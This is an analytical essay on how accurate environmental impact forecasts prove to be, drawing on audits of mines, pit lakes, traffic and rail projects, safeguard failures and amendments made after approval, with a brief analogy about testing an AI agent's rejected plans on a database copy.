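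One of the best results in the literature comes from Olympic Dam, a mine in South Australia. After ten years of monitoring, Read (1994) found in *A Retrospective View of the Quality of the Fauna Component* that the mine's impact statement had listed more than 95 percent of the amphibian, reptile and bird species later recorded there. It did worse on mammals, partly because the numbers of several desert species rise and fall abruptly, and rare species were hard to predict and to monitor. Read found the short field survey of little value but considered the accompanying literature review an integral part of the statement.

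This score is high, but the question was fairly easy. A species list is a prediction of which animals live in a place, not of how a mine will affect them. The 95 percent is also a share of the species that observers found, so listing animals that never turned up would not lower the statement's score.

Water chemistry is a harder test because the forecaster has to predict change over time. *Evaluation of Process Oriented Water Quality Predictions for Pit Lakes* (Hildebrandt, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) compared predictions with eight to ten years of measurements from two flooded mine pits in central Germany. For dissolved substances that hardly react, the average deviation was 9 percent at one lake and 4.5 percent at the other. Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel out in these averages.

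The errors were larger than those in calibration, when the researchers adjusted the model to data they already had. The deviations then were only 2.7 and 0.2 percent. A model usually fits the data used to tune it better than later data, so a reviewer who sees only the calibration results is likely to overestimate how accurate the forecasts will be.

The model was less accurate for substances that react. One of the lakes had repeatedly needed treatment for acidity, and as it turned acidic again, the predictions for dissolved iron and aluminium moved further from the measurements. The gap narrowed when the researchers added data on how two minerals dissolve. They already knew the direction of the error when they made this correction, so it would need to be tested on another lake or on later years.

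Predicting the size of animal populations has proved harder still. *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (2024) bases the conclusion in its title on tests of models of how species affect each other's numbers. Researchers fitted the models to 18 successive measurements of each experimental population, then predicted the 19th and checked whether the result was within 10, 25 or 50 percent of the real figure. Small populations were particularly hard to predict, because missing by a few individuals is a large percentage error, and they are often the ones that conservation is meant to protect. The ecologist Joanne Treweek, quoted in Canadian Consulting Engineer, says a lack of monitoring has held back predictive methods in the field.

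The researchers also compared the models with the simplest possible forecast, that no population would change. The same comparison is useful for impact statements, because many things near a new road or mine will stay roughly as they were, and a forecaster can be right quite often by predicting no effect. In 12 of Culhane's cases, the statement predicted no effect and the data showed none, and he found that these forecasts tended to be vague, obvious or trivial. Neither his accuracy rate nor the Aberdeen one shows how much better the forecasters did than if they had always predicted no change.

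### Has accuracy improved?

Road traffic forecasts have become more accurate. *How reliable are traffic forecasts?* (McCahill, 2019) reports that the average error was closer to 28 percent in the 1990s, compared with about 17 percent across the whole set of projects. Only a tenth of the projects opened before 2003, so the 1990s figure comes from a fairly small sample.

By contrast, a 2005 study of more than 210 transport projects by Bent Flyvbjerg and two co-authors concluded that demand forecasts were generally inaccurate and not improving, according to a literature review for the National Academies. More recently, *Are public transit investments based on accurate forecasts?* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that US forecasts of passenger numbers on public transport had improved but still differed substantially from the outcomes.

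The evidence on environmental effects is too thin to show whether predictions have become more accurate. The Aberdeen researchers saw no improvement between Cow Green in 1966 and Sullom Voe in 1976. Wood and colleagues later found a UK accuracy rate of 79 percent, well above the Aberdeen researchers' 57 percent, but they counted "nearly accurate" predictions as successes and studied different kinds of projects. Some of the increase may come from the more lenient standard.

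Recent audits tend to be narrow. The pit lake study covers one subject at two sites. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) checked the economic benefits that coal companies had promised in British Columbia, not the environmental effects. Other researchers grade the assessment reports without checking what happened. *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance*, a 2024 study of Indian assessments, used a checklist and found that the reports identified sources of pollution well. A report can score well on such a checklist and still predict the wrong pollution level. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment* sums up the field as a handful of accuracy studies with mixed results, in which forecasters often overestimate or underestimate impacts but rarely miss one altogether.

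Traffic forecasts are easier to check because researchers have one quantity, in one unit, before and after more than a thousand projects, whereas the impacts Culhane studied came in dozens of units. Better models have probably improved some environmental forecasts since Culhane's study, especially those of air and water pollution, but nobody can measure the improvement until someone collects comparable outcomes for many projects.

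### What a reviewer can learn from an accuracy rate

An accuracy rate is most useful as a base rate. About one in five of the checkable predictions in the UK audit was inaccurate, so a reviewer who receives a similar statement with a hundred checkable predictions should expect around twenty to be wrong. The reviewer cannot tell from the rate which ones will be wrong or by how much.

The reviewer needs to know the size of past errors. In *Post-development Auditing of EIA Predictive Techniques* (1999), Graham Wood proposed measuring the gap between prediction and outcome at each location, then looking for factors that explain where a technique goes wrong, and he tried this on three projects. The method could show, for example, that a noise model is reliable close to a road but much less reliable behind a hill, a difference that a verdict of "inaccurate" would hide.

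With enough past cases, forecasters can use the errors to put a range around a new forecast. *Estimating the uncertainty of traffic forecasts from their historical accuracy* (Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues, 2021) does this with quantile regression, a statistical method that can estimate, for example, the level that traffic on a given kind of road will exceed only one time in ten. Forecasters normally build such ranges by assuming how far each input to their model might vary. A range based on past errors also accounts for mistakes the forecasters did not think of, as long as similar mistakes happened before.

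Even simple averages help a reviewer judge a forecast. Across the 1,291 road projects, traffic was on average 6 percent lower than forecast, and the typical error was 17 percent. If a developer forecasts 20,000 vehicles a day, a reviewer who knows nothing else about the road might expect about 18,800, and it would not be surprising if the forecast were off by 3,400 in either direction. The percentage error would probably be larger on a minor road, since forecasts have been more accurate for busy roads.

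An overall rate is least helpful for the predictions that people argue about. In Culhane's audit, promises of mitigation had the best average rating, 3.28, mostly because agencies usually kept them. That raised the overall average without showing that anyone could foresee an environmental effect. Controversial impacts had the lowest average, 2.29. None of those forecasts was close, and the best rating any received was "complex" but arguably accurate.

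## Do the errors favour approval?

Forecasts of economic benefits usually err in favour of approval, while forecasts of environmental harm err in both directions. An error favours approval if it understates a harm or overstates a benefit. An accuracy rate doesn't show the direction of errors, because it treats forecasts that were too pessimistic the same as those that were too optimistic.

### Forecasts of environmental harm

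Buckley's Australian audit contains some of the best evidence that the errors favour approval. Predictions were on average 33 percent accurate where the impact proved worse than expected, and 53 percent accurate in the other cases. If these scores are simple ratios between forecast and actual impact, 33 percent corresponds to an impact three times the forecast, and 53 percent to one about half the forecast.

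These averages suggest that forecasters understated the harm in about 45 percent of their predictions, the share at which groups averaging 33 and 53 percent produce Buckley's overall 44 percent. They tended to miss by more when they understated the harm, but the comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat because the other group includes any predictions that were exactly right.

Greenhouse gas forecasts may follow a similar pattern. The Conversation's *1 in 5 fossil fuel projects overshoot their original estimations for emissions* reports that one gas project exceeded its estimate by 1,800 to 2,000 percent, or roughly twenty times the forecast amount. Four in five projects did not exceed their estimates, but a few errors of that size could still make total emissions much higher than forecast. Staying below an estimate also doesn't prove that the company forecast honestly, because a company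 has a reason to forecast high if the forecast may become a legal limit.

The US evidence suggests the opposite. In Culhane's sample, described in the Environment Canada volume, 25 impacts were smaller than forecast and 10 were larger. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in sixty samples. But a smaller impact can mean less harm or less benefit. Eight of the 25 smaller impacts and two of the 10 larger ones were physical or biological. If most of those were harms, the agencies overstated environmental damage more often than they understated it. Culhane's team also coded whether each outcome was better or worse than forecast, but his chapter does not give the totals.

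Culhane's ratings measure how accurate forecasts were, not whether the errors favoured the project, so low averages alone are weak evidence of a slant. He thought the low ratings for economic forecasts might fit the cynical view that agencies overstate the case for their projects. Forecasts of controversial effects also rated low, but people may argue most about the effects that are hardest to predict. Forecasts about a project's objectives, where an agency has the most reason to exaggerate, averaged 2.72 on his four-point scale, almost the same as the 2.74 for ordinary impacts.

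The Aberdeen audit in the same volume found that some predictions overstated impacts and others understated them. At the Redcar steelworks, five predictions overstated the impact and one understated it. In another project, two overstated it and seven understated it. Clark and his co-authors name that project as Sullom Voe, but their preceding sentences suggest they meant Cow Green. Together the two projects had seven overstatements and eight understatements. In all four audited projects, the inaccurate predictions also tended to describe impacts that never occurred. The researchers drew no firm conclusion about direction, and 15 classified errors are too few to support one.

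### Jobs, output and taxes from mines

British Columbia weighs the jobs and taxes forecast for a mine against the damage it will do, so a company can improve its chances of approval by overstating the benefits. *Does regulation delay mines?* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts with outcomes for 27 mines approved in the province since 1995 and due to open by 2022. On average, production was 77 percent below forecast, employment 88 percent and corporate tax about 100 percent. The abstract gives 82 percent for employment, but the results table gives 88, as does *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector* (Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey, 2025).

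These averages mostly reflect the 13 mines that have never operated, each of which counts as a shortfall of 100 percent. The results for mines that did operate are less extreme and rest on very little data:

| | All mines with enough data | Average shortfall | Mines that operated | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 24 | 77% | 11 | 49% |
| Employment | 17 | 88% | 4 | 47% |
| Corporate tax | 14 | 100% | 1 | 93% |

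Missing data pushes up the average shortfalls across all the mines. Anyone can confirm that an unopened mine employs nobody, but British Columbia does not require working mines to report their employment, and companies that own several mines often report only a combined tax figure. The audit therefore includes nearly every complete failure and leaves out many mines that may have done better. The operating mines produced 51 percent of the forecast output and employed 53 percent of the forecast number of workers, but the article's text mistakenly gives these figures as the shortfalls.

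A mine that opens late counts as producing nothing between its planned and actual opening, and production after its planned closing date does not count. Willow Creek, a coal mine, was due to operate from 1999 to 2013, but it opened in 2005 and was still operating in 2024. Its 82 percent production shortfall is a fair measure of what it delivered on the schedule its owner gave the government, but a poor guide to how much coal it will eventually produce.

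Even so, the forecasts for the 11 operating mines with production data were mostly too high. Three mines came within 6 percent of their forecasts, and the other eight produced at least a third less than forecast. None exceeded its forecast by more than 5 percent.

The companies mostly blamed the market. At Ruby Creek, for example, construction stopped during the 2008 financial crisis as the price of molybdenum fell. Nobody could have been expected to predict that crash, but metal prices often fall, and a forecast of 250 jobs a year doesn't account for the chance that the mine will never open. Al Bouchi and colleagues, who interviewed 12 experts on the province's mining industry, report that economic forecasts tend to leave out risk and volatility. They recommend that companies give ranges instead of single figures.

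A mine that never opens doesn't deliver its forecast benefits, but it also avoids most of its forecast harm, so the trade the government approved may be less one-sided than the missing benefits suggest. Some harm remains, however. Eleven of the 27 mines have spent an average of nine years in temporary closure, when the owner can lay off most of the workers and postpone restoring the land.

An earlier audit by Collard and colleagues covers three coal mines, Willow Creek, Wolverine and Brule, all of which operated, so unopened mines do not affect its results. The mines delivered 59 percent of the forecast employment and 34 percent of the forecast corporate tax. The later audit includes the same three mines, so the two audits are not independent.

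The Mining Association of British Columbia called the study "outdated", according to CTV News' *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis*. Its president said companies had left coal in the ground when prices were low and mined it after the study period ended in 2019, and that this later mining supported thousands of jobs. Conuma, which has run the three mines since 2016, did not dispute the study's numbers but said a 2021 jump in prices should have closed much of the gap.

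*Does regulation delay mines?* lists original forecasts that add up to 565 jobs at the three mines. Conuma employed 1,073 people by early 2023, so if most of them work at those mines, the benefits may have come late rather than not at all. But the companies had promised jobs and taxes over particular years, and the government used those promises to justify damage to the habitat of endangered caribou. When jobs come fifteen years late, different people may get them, and the habitat may already have been damaged.

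### Passenger and traffic forecasts

Transport has a larger set of comparable forecasts. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013, an online draft of their 2005 study) examined 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries. It compared the forecast available when the government decided to build with the actual number of passengers or vehicles in the first year of operation.

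Rail forecasts strongly tended to overestimate passenger numbers. In the 25 projects left after the researchers excluded two German projects as outliers, passenger numbers were on average 51.4 percent below forecast. They were more than 20 percent below forecast in 84 percent of these projects, and more than 20 percent above in none. With the German projects included, the average shortfall was 39.5 percent. The article's abstract reports the 51.4 percent shortfall as an average overestimate of 106 percent, which is measured against actual passenger numbers instead of the forecast. If 206 passengers are forecast and 100 travel, the forecast is 106 percent too high and the actual number is 51 percent below forecast.

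The road forecasts were also inaccurate, but their errors did not consistently favour approval. Half were off by more than 20 percent, and somewhat more of those were too low than too high. On average, actual traffic was 9.5 percent above forecast.

In later audits, the direction of the errors varied. Across the 1,291 road projects in the larger study, traffic averaged 6 percent below forecast. But for projects that opened in the 1990s, it averaged 15 percent above forecast, according to the National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research*. Deliberate exaggeration would not easily explain errors that change direction between periods.

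Economic conditions explain at least some of the errors. In Denmark, the average error in road forecasts grew from 3 to 55 percent between the late 1970s and the late 1980s. Forecasters had adjusted their models to the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, when traffic fell, and assumed the decline would last, but traffic soon far exceeded the forecasts.

The same error in a traffic forecast can favour approval in one part of an assessment and count against it in another. If planners expect too little traffic, they understate how many drivers will benefit from the road, which weakens the economic case for building it. They also understate noise and exhaust, which makes the road look less harmful to the environment.

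Cost estimates, by contrast, usually favour approval, even for roads. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives an average error in cost forecasts of 44.7 percent for rail, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 percent for roads. In his team's earlier work, nearly nine in ten transport projects cost more than forecast. Planners whose forecasts of one quantity are balanced may therefore still be biased when they forecast another.

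Newer rail forecasts may be more accurate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite early results for 19 newer US projects. Passenger numbers were more than 20 percent below forecast in 68 percent of these projects, compared with 84 percent of those in their own sample. They could not tell whether the difference was statistically significant, and most of the errors were still overestimates.

### Optimism and deliberate misstatement

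A forecast can favour approval because the forecaster is dishonest or too hopeful, or because of how decision-makers choose among projects. The result may look the same to an auditor in all three cases.

People can be too optimistic even when they aren't seeking approval. Flyvbjerg and colleagues retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about a team he joined in Israel to write a school curriculum. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. One of them then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

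The expert knew the relevant history but had not used it in the first estimate. People tend to forecast from the details of their own plan, so they overlook delays that are common in similar projects but not yet visible in theirs. Past outcomes can help correct this, but only if the forecaster or the reviewer looks them up.

There is also direct evidence of deliberate misstatement. Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected explanations for the forecast errors at 234 transport projects. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common explanation for rail, after uncertainty about where passengers would travel, but was not among the main ones for roads. The explanations came partly from project managers and partly from other researchers, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn that people's accounts of their actions often differ from what they do. A manager who says a predecessor slanted a forecast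 may be right, or may want to avoid blame.

Incentives could explain the difference between rail and road. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that rail projects compete harder for public money, which gives their promoters more reason to exaggerate. They quote the planning scholar Martin Wachs, who wrote that the most effective planner is sometimes the one who can "cloak advocacy in the guise of scientific or ...".

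Some slanted forecasts fall between honest error and deception. If a government wants people to switch from cars to trains, planners may feel obliged to assume that the policy will work. The forecast then describes what the government intends, although readers may take it as the planner's best estimate. In British Columbia, one expert whom Al Bouchi and colleagues interviewed called the overstatement of mining benefits "Optimism Bias". The expert may be right, but we cannot tell from the outcomes alone whether the companies believed their own forecasts.

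Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the rail errors are too consistent to be explained by ordinary uncertainty, and that their size and direction indicate that they were deliberate. They also point out that the forecasts had not improved in 30 years, and this lack of improvement is what one might expect if exaggeration helped to get projects built. But optimistic forecasters could also repeat their errors for 30 years if few people checked the results. Consistent errors can also arise even when every forecast is unbiased.

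### How selection creates a slant without dishonesty

Approved projects tend to have forecasts that are too favourable, because decision-makers are more likely to approve a project when random error makes its forecast look better. Suppose the true harm from a group of proposed projects averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3, so about two-thirds of the projects fall between 7 and 13. Each forecast equals the true harm plus a random error, which averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 3. The true harm and the error are both normally distributed. The government approves every project with a forecast below 10.

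The forecasts vary more than the true harms do because they also include the errors. The harms and errors are independent, so their variances, which are the squares of their standard deviations, add up to 9 + 9 = 18. The standard deviation of the forecasts is therefore √18, or about 4.24. The average of the lower half of a normal distribution is about 0.80 standard deviations below the overall average, so the approved projects have an average forecast of 10 − 0.80 × 4.24, or about 6.6.

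Half of the variance in the forecasts comes from real differences between projects and half from error. On average, then, only half of the gap between a forecast and 10 is real:

expected true harm = 10 + 9/(9 + 9) × (forecast − 10)

The approved projects have an average forecast harm of 6.6 but an expected harm of 8.3, so they turn out about a quarter worse than forecast, even though nobody lied or was optimistic.

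| | Average forecast | Average true harm | Share worse than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved projects | 6.6 | 8.3 | 75% |
| Rejected projects | 13.4 | 11.7 | 25% |
| All proposals | 10.0 | 10.0 | 50% |

The rejected projects would have done less harm than forecast, and their errors would have cancelled out those of the approved projects. But nobody builds rejected projects, so an auditor sees only the errors of the approved ones. The same calculation works in reverse for benefits. If a government builds the railways with the highest passenger forecasts, it will tend to choose those whose forecasts are too high.

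The effect is larger when approval is harder to get. If the government approved only projects with forecasts below 7, about a quarter of the proposals would pass. Their average forecast would be 4.5 and their average harm about 7.2, a gap of 2.7 instead of 1.7. If it approved nearly everything, the gap would almost disappear.

This limits how much selection by the government can explain in British Columbia. The database the researchers searched contained 33 approved projects from the period, and the authorities rejected only five other mines. With an approval rate of 87 percent, the gap in the example would be about 0.5, or 6 percent of the average forecast, which is far smaller than the 49 percent production shortfall at the mines that operated.

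But selection may start long before a government decision. A mining company examines many deposits and proposes the ones that look most profitable, and investors choose among the proposals. An error that makes a deposit look richer than it is improves its chances at each step. Nobody knows how much of the shortfall arose this way, because the discarded deposits never appear in an environmental assessment.

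Selection also weakens the argument that consistent errors in rail forecasts indicate intent. In the example, where real differences between proposals are as large as forecast errors, nine out of ten projects would fall short of their forecasts if the government built one proposal in five. That is about the same share as in the rail results. The average rail shortfall of about half is harder to explain this way, because the forecasts would need very large random errors. Selection probably explains some of the rail results, but we cannot tell how much from this calculation.

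The causes can also reinforce one another. If some promoters exaggerate and others do not, a government that relies on the forecasts will favour the exaggerators. Flyvbjerg and colleagues believe that many good projects have been rejected as a result. Forecasts for the projects that were built would then be more exaggerated than forecasts for all proposals, even if most forecasters were honest.

### What data would tell the causes apart

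Published audits mostly compare one forecast with one outcome for each project that went ahead. To separate the causes, researchers would need other comparisons:

| Comparison | Optimism | Deliberate misstatement | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted forecast and the proponent's private forecast | Both too favourable | Private one less favourable | Little difference |
| Forecasts and outcomes for all proposals, including rejected ones | Slant remains | Slant remains | No slant on average |
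| New forecast for an approved project, from fresh data | Slant remains | Slant shrinks if the incentive has gone | Slant disappears |

A company's private forecasts would be the most direct evidence that it deliberately misstated the ones it submitted. A mining company has internal budgets, and it may have a "bankable" feasibility study, detailed enough to show lenders. Al Bouchi and colleagues refer readers to a First Nations mining group that wants companies to disclose these studies when they negotiate benefits with Indigenous communities. If a company told the government to expect 500 jobs while it budgeted for 300, optimism would be a poor explanation for the difference. Internal budgets would be better evidence than feasibility studies, which may be slanted to attract lenders.

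A change in the rules could also help explain the slant. Al Bouchi and colleagues recommend that mines report their jobs, taxes and production each year in a public registry, next to the original forecasts. No agency in the province is now responsible for comparing the two. They expect companies to make more credible forecasts if they know others will check them. If the slant shrank soon after such a rule took effect, while the forecasting methods and the approval rate stayed the same, the companies could probably have forecast more accurately before, which would point to exaggeration or carelessness.

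Rejected proposals are the hardest to study, because nobody can observe the harm from a mine that was never built. Researchers could instead study projects that went ahead regardless of the forecast, for example because a law required them. They could also ask forecasters with no stake in the decision to assess every proposal before the government chooses. If the independent forecasts for the approved projects proved too favourable by the same amount as the proponents' forecasts, selection would be the likelier cause of the error.

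With an AI agent's plans, it is sometimes easier to find out what a rejected plan would have done. If a reviewer rejects a plan to change a database, someone can run it on a copy and see whether the predicted damage occurs. The copy will not show every effect on the people who use the real database, but it can supply some of the evidence about rejected proposals that audits of mines and railways lack.

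## What happens when safeguards fail or the plan changes?

When safeguards fail, the damage is usually closer to the forecast that assumed no safeguards than to the one that assumed they would work. The best evidence comes from a study of US metal mines, most of which polluted water that was supposed to stay within legal standards. Plans also change after approval. In British Columbia, the owners of about two-thirds of approved mines later asked to alter their projects.

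### Forecasts with and without the safeguards

Hardrock mines produce metals such as gold, copper and zinc. The rock at these mines often contains sulfides, which react with air and water to form acid. The acid dissolves toxic metals and carries them into streams and groundwater. Companies promise to prevent this with liners under their waste ponds, drains that catch leaks, and separate storage for the rock most likely to form acid.

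Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines*, checked how well such promises had worked. They identified 183 major US mines that had operated since 1975 and spent about 16 months obtaining the environmental documents. They read 104 documents covering 71 mines, then compared the forecasts with water measurements at 25 of those mines. An earlier conference paper from the same team, *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites* (Maest, Kuipers and colleagues, 2006), covers 70 mines and 24 case studies, two of them mines still under construction.

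The researchers recorded the forecasts before and after mitigation separately and rated each one low, moderate or high. "Low" meant the water would meet the standards. Mining caused water to exceed the standards at 19 of the 25 mines.

| | Surface water | Groundwater |
|---|---|---|
| Mines where mining caused an exceedance | 15 | 13 |
| Low impact forecast before mitigation | 3 | 2 |
| Low impact forecast after mitigation | 11 | 10 |

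The study's summary lists four mines instead of three for surface water before mitigation, but its categories then add up to 16 instead of 15.

This comparison favours pessimistic forecasts because it covers only the mines that exceeded the standards. A fairer test also includes the mines that stayed within the standards, and the study's groundwater results make this possible for 21 mines. At eight of them, the researchers found no exceedance they could clearly attribute to mining.

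Some mines had several forecasts, and the later ones may have benefited from hindsight. If we take the lowest forecast for each mine, the forecasts before mitigation were right at 16 of the 21 mines. The forecasts after mitigation were right at 9 of the 20 mines that had one. Of those 20 forecasts, 19 were low, so they were right about the clean mines and wrong about nearly all the others, and a reviewer could not have used them to tell the two groups apart.

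Two basic facts about a site were more informative. Thirteen mines were close to streams, or discharged into them, and had rock with a moderate or high potential to form acid or release contaminants. Eleven of these exceeded surface water standards, compared with four of the other twelve, although three of those twelve had no usable data. The real contrast may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers used each mine's highest rock rating from any document, including some that consultants wrote after problems had appeared.

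Kuipers and colleagues recommend that agencies use the forecast of a mine's impacts without mitigation to decide whether it needs a full impact statement. Under the usual practice, a company can avoid this more thorough review by promising untested safeguards.

### Why nearly every statement predicted acceptable water

Almost all the documents predicted that the water would meet the standards after mitigation. Without that prediction, the agency could not have approved the mine. If calculations show that untreated water would break a standard, the company can add safeguards to the plan until the forecast meets it. None of the companies in the case studies had run field or laboratory tests of how much their safeguards would improve the water. The forecasts appeared to rest on professional judgement or unstated assumptions.

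The rule has an exception for the water that fills an open pit after mining ends. Some states do not count this as state water, so they can approve a mine even if the pit water is forecast to be polluted. In the results that Maest and colleagues tabulate, 8 of the 12 mines with a pit water forecast were predicted to have moderate or high impact on that water even after mitigation, compared with only 5 of the 22 with a groundwater forecast. Pit water may be dirtier and harder to treat, but we would also expect a gap like this if the approval rule influenced the forecasts.

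Of the 13 mines with polluted groundwater, only the McLaughlin gold mine in California had forecasts that consistently predicted the pollution. An exemption also prevented the regional water board from taking enforcement action over groundwater there, so the company may have risked less by forecasting honestly.

McLaughlin later won environmental awards. In 1997, Wisconsin began requiring companies that wanted to mine sulfide ore to identify similar mines that had operated and closed without polluting water. One applicant offered McLaughlin as an example, although sulfate had been rising in wells below McLaughlin's waste rock since 1985. Wisconsin was in effect asking for a base rate, but a lack of enforcement actions is poor evidence that a mine hasn't polluted water if the regulator cannot enforce the standard.

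### How far to trust the mine study

Earthworks, a group that campaigns against environmental damage from mining, funded the study with support from the Wilburforce Foundation. Regulators and industry consultants commented on drafts, but the work was not independent of the dispute over mining.

The researchers also chose the case studies partly because data were easy to obtain. Mines with known pollution tend to have more data, so the 76 percent exceedance rate may be too high for mines in general. They tried to correct for this by including mines without notable problems. About 61 of the 71 mines had operated. Even if none of the 36 outside the case studies ever exceeded a standard, the rate for all mines that operated would be 31 percent.

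The forecasts are also old, from documents dated 1978 to 2004. Companies began to test their rock more thoroughly around 1990. That should have improved forecasts of impacts without mitigation, but testing rock does not show whether a liner will leak.

### How the safeguards failed

Safeguards failed at 16 of the 25 mines. The most common type of failure, at nine mines, was a leaking liner, a failed embankment or a spill of tailings, the finely ground waste left after processing. Forecasters misjudged the chemistry of the rock at 11 mines and the amount or movement of water at six. Some mines had more than one of these problems.

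At the Grouse Creek mine in Idaho, the company lined its tailings pond and built a drain underneath to catch leaks. The 1992 statement also mentioned a backup system to pump out and treat contaminated groundwater if necessary. The company had not installed this system when pollution escaped the drain and began to reach streams in 1995. It installed the system later, and monitoring has found no effect on surface water since 2001.

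At the Golden Sunlight mine in Montana, a laboratory test showed that the ore could form acid. The forecasters dismissed the result because the laboratory had ground the sample more finely than the rock would be at the mine, and because earlier mining there had not produced acid. The waste rock and tailings later did produce acid. The tailings pond also leaked because of errors in the liner's design and construction, and the operators sometimes failed to run the pumps meant to recover the contaminated water.

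Designers at Zortman and Landusky, also in Montana, planned for the largest storm they expected in a hundred years. At least four larger storms occurred in 25 years. If the estimate had been right and storms were independent, this would happen in only about one in 7,500 25-year periods, so the estimate was almost certainly too low.

These errors often affect both the forecast and the safeguard. Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2008) trace most missing or inadequate safeguards to mistakes about the rock or the water in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines*, a presentation with the same title as their report. A company that wrongly believes its rock cannot form acid will predict clean water and see no reason to build a treatment plant. They count safeguard failures at 18 of 22 mines in the presentation but 16 of 25 in the report, so the classification involves some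 judgement.

### Carrying out a safeguard and making it work

In the Environment Canada volume, Culhane found that agencies usually kept their mitigation promises, which seems to contradict the mine study. His team rated 22 of 35 mitigation forecasts "close" and, in a secondary rating, recorded 15 safeguards as done and one as not done.

Culhane's team mostly checked whether the agency had carried out the safeguard, while Kuipers and colleagues checked whether the water stayed clean. At Grouse Creek, the company installed the liner and the drain, but they did not stop the cyanide. Culhane's team would probably still have counted both safeguards as carried out.

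Together, the studies suggest that failure to deliver promised safeguards is the smaller problem. Missing, inadequate or never-installed safeguards were the trouble at only three of the 16 mines with safeguard failures. A reviewer who only asks for proof of installation would therefore miss most of the failures.

Companies sometimes treat a method's common use as proof that it works. The statement for Idaho's Thompson Creek mine described its methods for isolating acid-forming rock as "demonstrated by their use throughout the mining industry". The methods did not prevent pollution there, and the company had to add more safeguards. Widespread use shows that companies can carry out a method, but a reviewer also needs to know how often the method has kept water clean.

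In the international review by Singh and colleagues, the writers of about a fifth of the 68 statements judged the significance of impacts both before and after mitigation. These writers were confident in mitigation. Of the 447 significant impacts for which they proposed a safeguard, they expected the safeguard to make 425 (95 percent) insignificant. The researchers found no statement that assessed both how well a safeguard would work and how uncertain that was.

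The mine study does not prove that 95 percent is too high, because it counted mines instead of individual impacts. Suppose a mine depends on 20 safeguards, each with an independent 95 percent chance of working. The chance that they all work is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so about 64 percent of such mines would have at least one failure. This matches the share Kuipers and colleagues found, but only because the example uses 20 safeguards. Forecasters can be right about nearly every safeguard and still wrongly predict that the whole mine will meet the standards.

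A forecast after mitigation usually leaves out the chance of failure altogether. If that chance is *p*, and a failed safeguard does nothing at all, then:

expected harm = (1 − *p*) × harm with the safeguard + *p* × harm without it

Suppose a waste pond would leak 100 tonnes of sulfate without a liner and 5 tonnes with one. If one liner in five fails, the expected leak is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24 tonnes, almost five times the forecast after mitigation. To calculate this, a reviewer needs a failure rate from similar projects and both forecasts, because the forecast after mitigation alone doesn't show how bad a failure would be.

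A safeguard may also have to work for longer than the company exists. Acid can drain from a mine for decades or centuries, but most of the nine mining statements that Singh and colleagues checked for this risk covered no more than four years after closure. Only one, for a mine in British Columbia, covered as long a period as research on acid drainage suggests it should.

### Changes after approval

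Even an accurate forecast may not apply to the project the company builds. At Zortman and Landusky, the original 1979 statements assumed that the company would mine only oxide ore, which is unlikely to form acid. The company later dug into rock that contained sulfides and used some of the waste to build foundations in stream valleys. No statement assessed the consequences of the expansion until 1996, by which time the mine had polluted streams and groundwater.

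In British Columbia, a company that wants to change an approved mine applies for an amendment to its environmental certificate. *Undermining environmental assessment laws* (2022) examines all such applications for the 23 mines the province approved between 2002 and 2020. The owners of 15 mines applied for 49 amendments, and the province granted 48. The exception was for Prosperity, a proposed mine that the federal government had rejected. The researchers judged that 20 of the approved amendments, at ten mines, were likely to harm water.

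That figure comes from reading documents rather than measuring water. The list of 20 includes a road crossing at the Mt. Milligan mine that was meant to help fish pass. The Wilburforce Foundation, which had supported the US mine study, also paid for publishing this one. The approval rate is also hard to interpret, because some of the 49 applications were for routine matters such as a change of owner, and companies may not submit requests they expect to lose.

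The company running the Brucejack gold mine asked for higher limits on antimony, ammonia and arsenic in its discharge because it was already exceeding the old ones. The province's environment ministry concluded that the increase would not harm the creek, and the province approved it. An auditor who later compared the discharge with the new limits might find full compliance and never learn that the mine had exceeded the original ones.

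At Mt. Milligan, the company had overestimated how much water it would have. The mill shut down when the supply ran critically low, and the company then obtained several amendments to take water from nearby lakes, streams and wells. The original assessment had not considered the effects of doing so.

Some amendments also depend on new safeguards. In 2017, the province let the Fording River coal operation store more acid-forming rock, provided a water treatment plant was running by 2018. According to *Undermining environmental assessment laws*, no plant was operating by May 2021.

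Many changes came soon after approval. Five of the ten mines with water-related amendments first applied for one within a year of receiving their certificate, and half of all the water-related applications came within three years. The researchers point out that a company could propose a modest project and expand it later, when there is less public scrutiny, but they have no evidence that any company planned this. Engineers also learn more about a site as they build, which can lead them to change the design. At the Redcar steelworks, design changes made most of the predictions untestable.

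Amendments usually received a lighter review. The province classed only one of the 48 as complex, the category that required consultation. Decisions on the 20 water-related amendments took between 6 and 502 days, with an average of 188. The researchers found that the documents were often long but contained few numbers, and that officials sometimes approved a change while acknowledging gaps in the evidence.

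Dividing a change into stages can weaken the review further. The company running the Wolverine coal mine wanted to add another pit. The province first let it clear land and remove soil outside the approved area, without a public comment period, so that construction could start promptly if the pit was approved. The province approved the pit several months later. By then the company had already done some of the damage, so refusal would have prevented less of it and wasted the money spent on preparation.

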